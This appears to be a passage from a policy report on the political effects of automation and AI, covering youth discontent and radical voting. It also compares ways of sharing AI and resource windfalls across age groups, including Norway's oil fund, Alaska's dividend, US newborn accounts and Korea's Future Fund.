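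Anelli and colleagues tested these possibilities with survey data on nearly 100,000 voters. The link between automation and radical-right voting remained when they accounted for Chinese imports, lasting differences between regions and regional trends. It also remained when they left out car workers and when they used North American robot purchases as the instrument. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they cannot rule out every shock that hits the same industries throughout the rich world.

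The survey analysis also counts people who never got a job that automation eliminated. It estimates what work each person would probably have done in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. A 30-year-old who would once have worked in a car plant counts as exposed even if they now clean offices. This makes the study more relevant to AI, because the young Americans it has affected so far have mostly missed out on being hired.

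A one-standard-deviation rise in personal exposure to automation increases the chance of voting for the radical right by 1.3 or 2.8 percentage points, depending on the measure of each occupation's automation risk. More exposed people are also less satisfied with democracy and feel less able to influence politics. Excluding people born after 1980 gives similar results, so young voters do not account for the effect.

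Left-wing parties did not benefit, although people at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that tight budgets made promises of compensation less believable and that unions had lost influence. Anelli and other researchers later found that robots reduced union membership in exposed regions, mainly because jobs moved to industries where fewer people join unions.

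### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, used a similar measure to study how the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 American counties. Counties at the 75th percentile of robot exposure moved about 0.9 percentage points more towards Donald Trump than counties at the 25th percentile. The average county moved 5.9 points, so robot exposure accounts for only a small part of the swing.

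That estimate relies on American robot purchases, which other events in the United States could have influenced. Frey and colleagues also tried European purchases as an instrument, but with all their controls included, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

They then calculated what would have happened if robot exposure had grown 95 percent less before the election. In that scenario, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote, about 600 votes, and she needed the state to win the election, so a slightly smaller robot effect would have left Trump the winner. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed, although factories without robots might have lost business to foreign competitors.

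### Workers who keep their jobs

Fear of losing status may matter more to radical-right voting than losing a job. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed people in routine jobs in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Such jobs make up about 25 to 30 percent of employment in rich democracies. Those who stayed in these shrinking occupations became more receptive to socially conservative and right-wing populist parties, while those who lost their jobs were more concerned with economic help. An early version of the paper reports that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether their new situation was better or worse.

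*Who is left behind* similarly distinguishes falling behind other people from becoming poorer, and finds that falling behind drives support for the populist radical right.

Routine occupations have shrunk mainly because people retire and fewer newcomers replace them. AI may be shrinking some office occupations in the same way. If so, the political reaction could come both from 45-year-olds who still have their jobs but see their profession losing standing and from 23-year-olds who are no longer hired into it. However, Kurer studied work that was already in decline, while many experienced office workers expect AI to make them more productive.

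### Early studies of AI and politics

Few studies examine AI itself, and their findings conflict. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?* uses surveys from 26 European countries and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are more likely to support radical-right parties. It links this to lower political trust and to people blaming migration for their problems. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that exposed workers in Western Europe are less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right. It attributes this to these workers expecting AI to raise their pay.

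The two studies cover different countries, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 26-country study also uses surveys from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so it can show how people in jobs that AI might affect were already voting, but not how generative AI changed their votes.

In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues compare US presidential votes before and after ChatGPT. They measure AI adoption by the ratio of AI-related job vacancies to unemployed people in each county. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. They attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the party in power for a stronger local economy, and partly to educated workers moving in.

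An effect of 3.4 points seems very large when one standard deviation is only about a 0.1 percent increase in the share of AI vacancies. Counties that attract AI employers may differ from others in ways the controls miss. Because the Democrats held the presidency, the result does not show that an AI boom helps the left when the right is in power. Most importantly, the study measures jobs that AI creates, not those it removes.

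Other American data show where workers exposed to AI live, but not how AI affects their votes. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, find that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. Exposed office jobs tend to be in cities, which favoured the Democrats long before generative AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026) find that Democrats use AI more than Republicans, but the gap disappears after adjusting for education, industry and occupation.

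*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to get involved in decisions about AI, than those who read that it creates jobs. The same paper reports a similar pattern in surveys of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. The experiments measured reactions to a short text, and those reactions may fade quickly.

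Worry about AI does not necessarily lead to action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 43 percent said they would sign an online petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent did. Reading a pessimistic political statement made people 6.7 points more likely to want government action. Optimistic or balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign anything.

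These results suggest that AI could cause people to withdraw from politics rather than rebel. If discouraged young people stop voting, older people will have even more influence over pensions and taxes, and there will be no street protests to make the problem visible.

An outsider may still have an opening. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33 percent of American voters considered both main parties inadequate on AI. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by more than 40 points, while men over 50 were almost evenly divided. A party that campaigned against AI could use this age gap, but the poll does not show that young voters would choose a party on this issue.

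### Youth unemployment and radical parties after 2008

The financial crisis was a harsher test of what happens when young people cannot find work. In 2013, more than half of people under 25 in the Greek and Spanish labour forces were unemployed. Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal as unemployment rose.

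Yann Algan and colleagues (2017) found that in European regions where unemployment rose more, people also lost more trust in national and European institutions and voted more for populist parties. They used the size of each region's construction industry before the crisis to isolate the job losses it caused. Their results cover all ages, so they do not show whether young people reacted more strongly.

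The crisis transformed the Greek party system. Syriza, a radical left party, rose from under 5 percent of the vote in 2009 to 36 percent in January 2015, while the centre-left Pasok fell from 44 percent to under 5 percent. But Syriza opposed pension cuts, as did Podemos, the new left-wing party that attracted many young Spaniards. Before Spain's mass protests of 2011, the group Youth Without a Future campaigned with the slogan "no house, no job, no pension, no fear". Its members were angry that they might never receive a pension themselves, rather than at older people for having one.

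Young Germans have also moved towards parties outside the old mainstream. According to exit polls, about 25 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds voted for the Left party in the 2025 election and 21 percent for the far-right AfD. The Left's vote share in this age group was almost three times its share in the whole electorate, while the AfD's share was about the same in both. Both parties campaigned for higher pensions, so a vote for either is poor evidence of opposition to spending on the old, though it can express anger about rents, migration or the economy.

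South Korea comes closer to a generational revolt. After parliament agreed in 2025 to raise pension contributions, younger politicians from rival parties jointly objected that the deal put too much of the cost on the young. Lee Jun-seok, who ran for president that year and wanted a separate pension system for younger people, won only 8 percent of the vote, but exit polls put his share at 37 percent among men in their twenties and about 10 percent among women of the same age. Young women face the same contribution rates, so pensions cannot explain most of his support. He was also known for opposing feminism.

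### The causes of recent youth-led protests

Young people have helped bring down several governments since 2024. The table lists some of the largest protest movements they helped lead.

| Country | What set off the protests | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Government jobs reserved for descendants of independence fighters | The prime minister fled |
| Kenya, 2024 | Tax increases | The president withdrew the tax bill |
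| Nepal, 2025 | A social media ban and corruption | The prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Water and power cuts | The army took power |
| Morocco, 2025 | Poor hospitals and schools | The government promised more spending on both |
| Peru, 2025 | Compulsory pension membership, crime and corruption | Congress removed the president |
| Bulgaria, 2025 | Higher taxes and pension contributions, and corruption | The government resigned |

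These protests show that young people can unsettle governments quickly, but they were mostly about jobs, prices, public services and corruption. Many took place in countries with young populations and small pension systems, so they are weak evidence about conflict between generations in Italy or Japan.

Pensions played a part in two cases. Peru required all adults to join a pension scheme, but many of them would have been saving for their own retirement. Bulgaria is a better comparison because its population is old and its government planned to raise workers' contributions. The planned increase helped start the protests, but protesters of all ages directed their anger mainly at politicians they considered corrupt, and the protests did not become a campaign against pensioners.

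### Would protected pensions turn the young against the system?

The argument that automation and generational grievance would unsettle politics starts with AI making it harder for young people to start a career while raising the value of assets that older people own. Governments then protect pensions as the wage bill shrinks, so younger workers have to pay more. Because these workers cannot outvote the old, they conclude that elections will never help them and turn to radical parties or protest.

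Evidence supports some of this. AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, though the total loss is still small. Older electorates have often kept their existing benefits. Some younger cohorts are poorer than the ones before them. Britons born in the early 1980s had about half the median household wealth that those born in the 1970s had at the same age, according to the Atlantic Council article.

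Disappointment of this kind can affect how people vote. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) used German household data to compare the status people could have expected, given their childhood circumstances, with the status they achieved as adults. Less educated men who fell short were especially drawn to the far right. If AI closes off careers that graduates had been led to expect, it could spread this disappointment to a group that has so far been less likely to support far-right parties.

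The argument is weaker on who pays, because the people who lose most from AI are often not the people who pay most for pensions. A 23-year-old without a job, for example, pays no pension contributions. Someone who wanted a $60,000 office job and takes a $40,000 shop job does lose in both ways. If the contribution rate rises from 12 to 16 percent and they bear the whole increase, they pay an extra $1,600 a year. But missing out on the office job costs them $20,000 a year, so they are more likely to be angry about work than about pensions.

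They would also have to blame older people. Yet almost half of under-30s in Cato's survey sided with retirees, and many did not know that their payroll taxes fund current pensions. Those who feel exploited may blame several groups at once. A popular French internet meme shows "Nicolas", a worker of about 30 whose taxes support both a comfortable retired couple and a man with an Arab name who represents immigrants on benefits.

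People who are anxious about the economy often direct that anxiety at migrants, even when machines are the cause. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people proposed laying off more immigrants when a company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was restructuring for other reasons. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* finds that the 37.5 percent of respondents who expect AI to have broadly negative economic effects also favour limiting immigration and taxing and regulating AI. Limits on immigration would make pensions harder to fund in ageing countries, because working-age immigrants help to fund them.

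Family support also makes young people less likely to revolt against pensioners. Young people in Italy, Spain and Greece typically leave home at about 30, and during the euro crisis many unemployed adults relied on a parent's wage or pension. Cutting pensions would have reduced the income of many of these households. Parents differ in how much they can help, so a graduate whose parents can pay the rent may wait for a good job, while one with poorer parents must take whatever is available. AI may therefore create as much resentment between young people from rich and poor families as between young and old.

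Having few young voters does not guarantee stability either. People under 30 made up about 13 percent of eligible voters at Germany's 2025 election. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and a fifth of them switched to a new party, that party would gain 2.6 percent of the national vote. This is far more than the roughly 9,500 votes by which the left-wing populist BSW missed the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament. Had BSW entered, the present governing coalition would not have had a majority.

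Whether young people's frustration becomes that serious depends partly on how much help they get. Tim Vlandas and Daphne Halikiopoulou found that, in European Parliament elections, higher unemployment increased far-right support only where unemployment benefits or protection against dismissal were weak. Neither policy helps someone who has never had a job, unless governments change the rules.

Redistribution may be easier to fund than it was after 2008. The economist Italo Colantone told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, unlike those that lose out to foreign competition, so their profits can help pay for redistribution. The same could be true of firms adopting AI, although pensioners would compete for the revenue. Kurer's findings suggest that benefits alone may still not satisfy people whose main fear is losing status. Paid training for skilled work could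 help a graduate shut out of a profession more than monthly benefit payments would, provided the work still exists when the training ends.

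## Case studies: how windfalls and new capital accounts have been shared across ages

Norway and Alaska both had to decide who would benefit from oil that few of their residents had helped produce. Norway saves the revenue in a fund and spends the returns through its budget. Alaska's fund pays part of its returns to residents in equal cash sums. AI profits differ from oil revenue in important ways, but both funds have operated for decades, while plans to share AI gains are mostly untried.

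### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, six years before the government had a surplus to put into it. The state's net revenue from oil and gas goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad, mostly in shares. Since 2001, a spending rule has limited withdrawals, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. Governments assumed a return of 4 percent a year until 2017 and have assumed 3 percent since. They can withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom.

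Norway's Government Pension Fund Global has no pension obligations, despite its name. It was worth about 20 trillion kroner in 2025, or roughly 3.6 million kroner ($350,000) per resident. The government withdrew about 540 billion kroner that year, more than the cost of state old-age pensions. The money goes into the general budget, where it helps pay for schools and hospitals as well as pensions, and keeps taxes lower. Older Norwegians benefit a great deal because they draw heavily on that budget, although no law reserves any of the money for them.

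The rule protects later generations by leaving the capital intact, but it will not cover the rising cost of ageing. Once oil revenue ends, withdrawals will stay about the same in real terms while the economy grows. A withdrawal worth 13 percent of GDP (excluding oil and gas), roughly today's level, would fall below 10 percent after 20 years of 1.5 percent growth, while pension and care costs rose. Norway therefore also linked pensions to life expectancy in 2011.

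### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, and the state constitution protects its principal. Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay a yearly dividend so that residents would have a reason to defend it from politicians.

The original dividend plan strongly favoured older people. Each adult would have received $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, and children would have received nothing. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982, and Alaska instead paid every resident, including children, $1,000.

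The dividend formula adds up the fund's realised income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and divides half of that among eligible applicants. If the fund earned $4 billion every year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividend pool $2.1 billion. With 630,000 recipients, each would get about $3,300. Parents collect their children's dividends, so a family of five receives five payments. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

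Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a collapse in oil prices left it with a large budget deficit. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that legislators have to approve the dividend annually like other spending, regardless of the formula. A 2018 law allows the state to draw about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year but does not specify how much of that should go to residents.

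Legislators have fought over the split ever since. They paid more than $3,200 per person in 2022, when oil prices were high, but only $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 dividend bought less than a third as much as the first one. Cutting the dividend takes the same amount from a child as from a wealthy adult, so poor and large families lose the largest share of their income. However, children may get some of the money back through public services. In 2025, legislators also overrode a veto to raise basic school funding by $700 per student.

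From the 1970s, Alaska also paid residents over 65 a monthly "longevity bonus", which reached $250. Legislators began closing the programme to new applicants in the 1990s, and Governor Frank Murkowski vetoed its remaining funding in 2003. The equal dividend is still paid. But only about 6 percent of Alaskans were over 65 at the time, so this is weak evidence of what would happen in Italy or Japan.

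### Accounts for American newborns and a deduction for over-65s

The 2025 US tax law includes new benefits for newborns and older people. Children born between 2025 and 2028 can receive $1,000 in an investment account known as a Trump Account. People aged 65 and over can deduct an extra $6,000 from their taxable income in each of those years. The cost estimates in the table come from the Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises Congress.

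| | Accounts for newborns | Deduction for over-65s |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $1,000, paid once | $720 a year at a 12% tax rate, $1,320 at 22% |
| Who qualifies | US citizens born 2025–2028, at any family income | People aged 65 and over; shrinks above an income of $75,000 and ends at $175,000 (for couples, $150,000 and $250,000) |
| Total cost | About $15 billion | About $90 billion |
| How to get it | A parent claims the account and requests the deposit | The taxpayer claims it on a tax return |
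| Recipients | About 1.7 million by December 2026 | About 34 million expected |

Older people therefore get about six times as much in total. A retiree who pays tax at 12 percent saves nearly $2,900 over the four years, almost three times what a newborn receives. But the poorest retirees gain nothing because they owe no income tax, while the newborn deposit is the same for rich and poor.

Only about a quarter of eligible children have received the $1,000 deposit, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). The Treasury finished creating accounts automatically in October, so nearly 70 million now exist. But it pays the deposit only after a parent claims the account and asks for the money. A September survey found that 65 percent of parents whose children qualified for the deposit had heard of the accounts. In Maine, about 40 percent of families joined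 a similar programme when parents had to opt in.

It is unclear how far poorer families are missing out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that 86 percent of participants came from families earning less than $200,000 (Gore, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). The large majority of American families earn less than that, so the figure does not show whether the poorest have signed up.

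By December, 27 million accounts held just over $9 billion, or about $330 each. About $1.7 billion of this came from federal deposits and more than $1 billion from friends and relatives. Most of the rest probably came from Michael and Susan Dell, who pledged $250 each to 25 million children, according to PlanSponsor's *Bessent*. If so, the Dells' gift has reached many more children than the federal deposit.

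The accounts can hold only index funds until the child turns 18, when they become ordinary retirement accounts. At a 5 percent real return, the $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 by then. If the family also added the maximum $5,000 every year, the account would hold about $143,000. Every eligible newborn gets a small stake in the stock market, but parents who can afford to contribute can gain far more from the tax advantages.

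Britain's Child Trust Fund put at least £250 into accounts for children born from September 2002, and the tax authority opened accounts for families who did not do so themselves. In 2010, a new coalition government announced it would end these payments to save money. It also introduced the triple lock on the state pension, which has since raised pension spending by far more than the accounts cost. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have not claimed their accounts, many because they do not know they have one.

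### Proposals for public stakes in American AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal in June 2026. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). This would give half of each company to a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund for citizens. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

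The plan would take most from wealthy older shareholders and pay children and adults equally. But its 5 percent dividend is less cautious than Norway's 3 percent rule. If the shares returned 3 percent a year after inflation, the fund would lose about a third of its real value in 20 years. If the shares lost half their value, the dividend would halve too. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in share prices, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

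The proposal polls well, but Congress has not passed it, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller transfer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested every leading American AI developer give 5 percent of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's. At OpenAI's March valuation, its contribution would be worth $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that the shares could go into Trump Accounts. Spread across 70 million accounts, OpenAI's shares would be worth about $610 per child. If a fund instead kept the shares and divided 3 percent of their value among all Americans each year, each person would get less than $4 annually.

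In 2021, Altman proposed a more ambitious fund, to which large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Adults would receive cash and shares from the fund, but children would not.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the AI company Anthropic, links its proposals to the unemployment rate. The first step, at around 5 percent, includes opening accounts like these to more people and letting them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, the priority becomes larger unemployment benefits. A basic income or public wealth fund might follow only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg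 Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

This order has a drawback for young people, because the national unemployment rate could stay low long after firms have stopped hiring graduates. Anthropic does recommend watching other signals, including labour force participation, wages and the labour share.

Both companies have an interest in how the government taxes and regulates them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may hope to reduce political opposition, and that a government with a stake in the company would be more likely to bail it out. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, but no legal mechanism for them existed in June, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). An AI wealth fund was still only an idea in October, when *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley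 companies are too different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds.

### South Korea's citizens' dividend

South Korea already has an AI windfall to divide because demand for AI chips has sharply raised its chipmakers' taxes. In May 2026, presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom proposed sharing the gains through a citizens' dividend. The country's main share index fell as much as 5.1 percent on the day of his proposal, then recovered part of the loss after he explained that he meant to use existing tax revenue, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that Norway's fund inspired the proposal and that the presidential office called it Kim's personal view.

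In July, President Lee Jae Myung said he would instead create a fund to invest in future industries and policies for younger generations (The Korea Times, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*, 2026). The government later added regional development and education to the fund's aims (Jun, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, 2026). Parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December, and the Future Fund should start next year with 201.5 trillion won, or about $150 billion (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026).

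The idea of a dividend returned almost immediately. Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, called for a "K-Bonus" because real household incomes had fallen 2.1 percent in a year despite the chip boom. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that some analysts think the government could use about 7.8 trillion won, a fifth of the fund's planned spending for 2027, to give each resident about 150,000 won ($114). Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute objects that the government can shift money only between existing programmes, so a dividend would need a supplementary budget. The opposition calls the bonus "a bill sent to future generations" and warns that it would add to inflation.

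The Future Fund also differs from Norway's in that it plans to spend 39 trillion won in 2027, nearly a fifth of its starting capital. Under Norway's 3 percent rule, it could spend only about 6 trillion won a year, enough to pay each resident about 117,000 won annually, which is not much less than the one-off bonus.

So far, Korea has not put this money into pensions, although it is ageing faster than almost any other country. This is some evidence that ageing electorates do not always claim new revenue for the old. Youth employment has fallen for 49 months in a row, which may have made it easier to win support for helping young people. But the fund also supports industry and regions, and how much each age group gets will depend on later budgets.

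### Dividing 1 percent of GDP

The choice of instrument makes a large difference to each age group. Suppose the United States has a one-year AI windfall of 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion. The country has 340 million people, of whom 73 million are children and 61 million are over 64. About 3.6 million babies are born there each year.

Equal cash payments would give each person about $910. Accounts opened at birth would give each child born that year about $86,000, which would grow to about $147,000 by age 18 at a 3 percent real return. A pension fund earning the same return could pay out $9.3 billion a year, or about $150 for each person over 64. The table assumes that people die at 85 and that the number of retirees stays the same. It also includes a one-year cut in payroll tax.

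| Use of $310 billion | Newborn | Jobless 23-year-old | 45-year-old earning $60,000 | 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash | $910 | $910 | $910 | $910 |
| Accounts at birth | $86,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fund that supports pensions | $3,000 in total, from age 65 | $3,000 in total, from age 65 | $3,000 in total, from age 65 | $2,300 in total, over 15 years |
| Lower payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $1,700 | $0 |

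Of these, only equal cash immediately helps the 23-year-old, but $910 is not much for someone without a wage. The birth accounts exclude everyone already born, including the cohort that AI has affected most so far. Governments could instead divide the money among all children, at about $4,200 each, or among young adults, as in the universal basic capital that Benzell and Ye simulated. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues favour helping working-age households save more, especially in ageing countries with low savings and among self-employed people with little social protection.

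If the windfall came every year, a newborn would do about equally well with equal cash, which would pay about $77,000 over 85 years, as with a birth account, which would provide $86,000 at the start. Politically, the plans differ because equal cash would also pay the roughly 255 million adults who can vote on the plan or already have children to support.

The pension fund pays little in its first year because it keeps the capital. With a new deposit of the same size every year, it would grow to 20 percent of today's GDP after 20 years and pay retirees about $3,000 each a year. People who are 45 today would benefit for their whole retirement, while most 70-year-olds would die before the payments became large. If the government used the returns to hold down contributions instead of raising pensions, the gain would go to workers.

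A payroll tax cut of 2.9 percentage points would cost the same $310 billion. It would help workers in proportion to their pay, up to the earnings ceiling, if employers passed on their share of the cut in wages. It could also encourage firms to hire, but it would not directly help people who remain out of work.

Earlier retirement concentrates the money on people in their early sixties. The windfall could pay a pension of $24,000 to about 13 million people for a year, roughly the number of Americans aged 62 to 64. Many of them already draw a pension, which would lower the cost, but the government would also lose contributions from those who stopped work. Young people would gain only if they could fill the jobs left open.

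### What helped arrangements last

Norway and Alaska both set rules before most of the money arrived, when fewer people depended on it. Alaskans had already seen their state spend $900 million from a 1969 sale of oil leases within a few years. Alaska's constitution has kept politicians from spending the fund's principal, but the dividend formula, which is only an ordinary law, failed in the first serious budget crisis. Norway's spending rule has even less legal force, but it has lasted because the main parties have kept supporting it.

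Korea is writing its windfall rules during the boom. It counts revenue as a windfall when receipts rise above their long-term trend because of a structural change or a large economic swing. The trend is open to dispute, and a government that wants to spend more could choose a lower trend.

Visible payments give people something to defend, as Hammond intended, which is probably why Alaska still pays a dividend, though not at its original size. Such payments are not essential, since Norway's fund makes no direct payments to individuals. They can also make it harder to save money or pay for schools, because voters notice a smaller dividend sooner than a worse education system.

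For a similar reason, broad eligibility helps a scheme survive. Alaska's dividend reaches working parents as well as retirees, and it outlasted the longevity bonus. Britain's accounts were open to every newborn, but their owners could not vote or spend the money for 18 years, so ministers could end new payments without taking income from any current voter. American accounts may face the same problem when deposits for newborns expire after 2028. The deduction for over-65s expires at the same time, but tens of millions of voters would notice its loss on their next tax return.

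These cases cannot show how much each feature mattered. Norway is rich and has strong public institutions, Alaska has a small and young population, and both became well known partly because their funds survived.

### Oil revenue and AI profits

Norway can tax oil profits at 78 percent and still attract investment because oil companies cannot move its oilfields to another country. AI companies can move software, patents and some of their profits much more easily, although data centres and chip factories are harder to move. In Benzell and Ye's simulations, a corporate tax rise in one country backfired because capital moved abroad.

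Norway and Alaska also had a claim to the oil from the start. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government that wants a half stake in them has to take or buy the shares. The fall in Korean share prices in May shows how quickly investors can react when they think a government might take or buy shares.

Most ageing countries have no leading AI companies to tax. In AI, Italy is more like an oil importer than like Norway. It could buy foreign shares through a public fund, as Norway does through a fund whose largest holdings include Nvidia. But Italy would have to borrow or save the money first, and share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI.

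AI might also reduce the wages that pay for pensions, which oil revenue did not do. The job losses in Dynan and colleagues' capital-only scenario would cost Social Security about $79 billion a year. If the windfall were 1 percent of GDP, about a quarter of it would go to replacing those lost contributions before anyone received a dividend.
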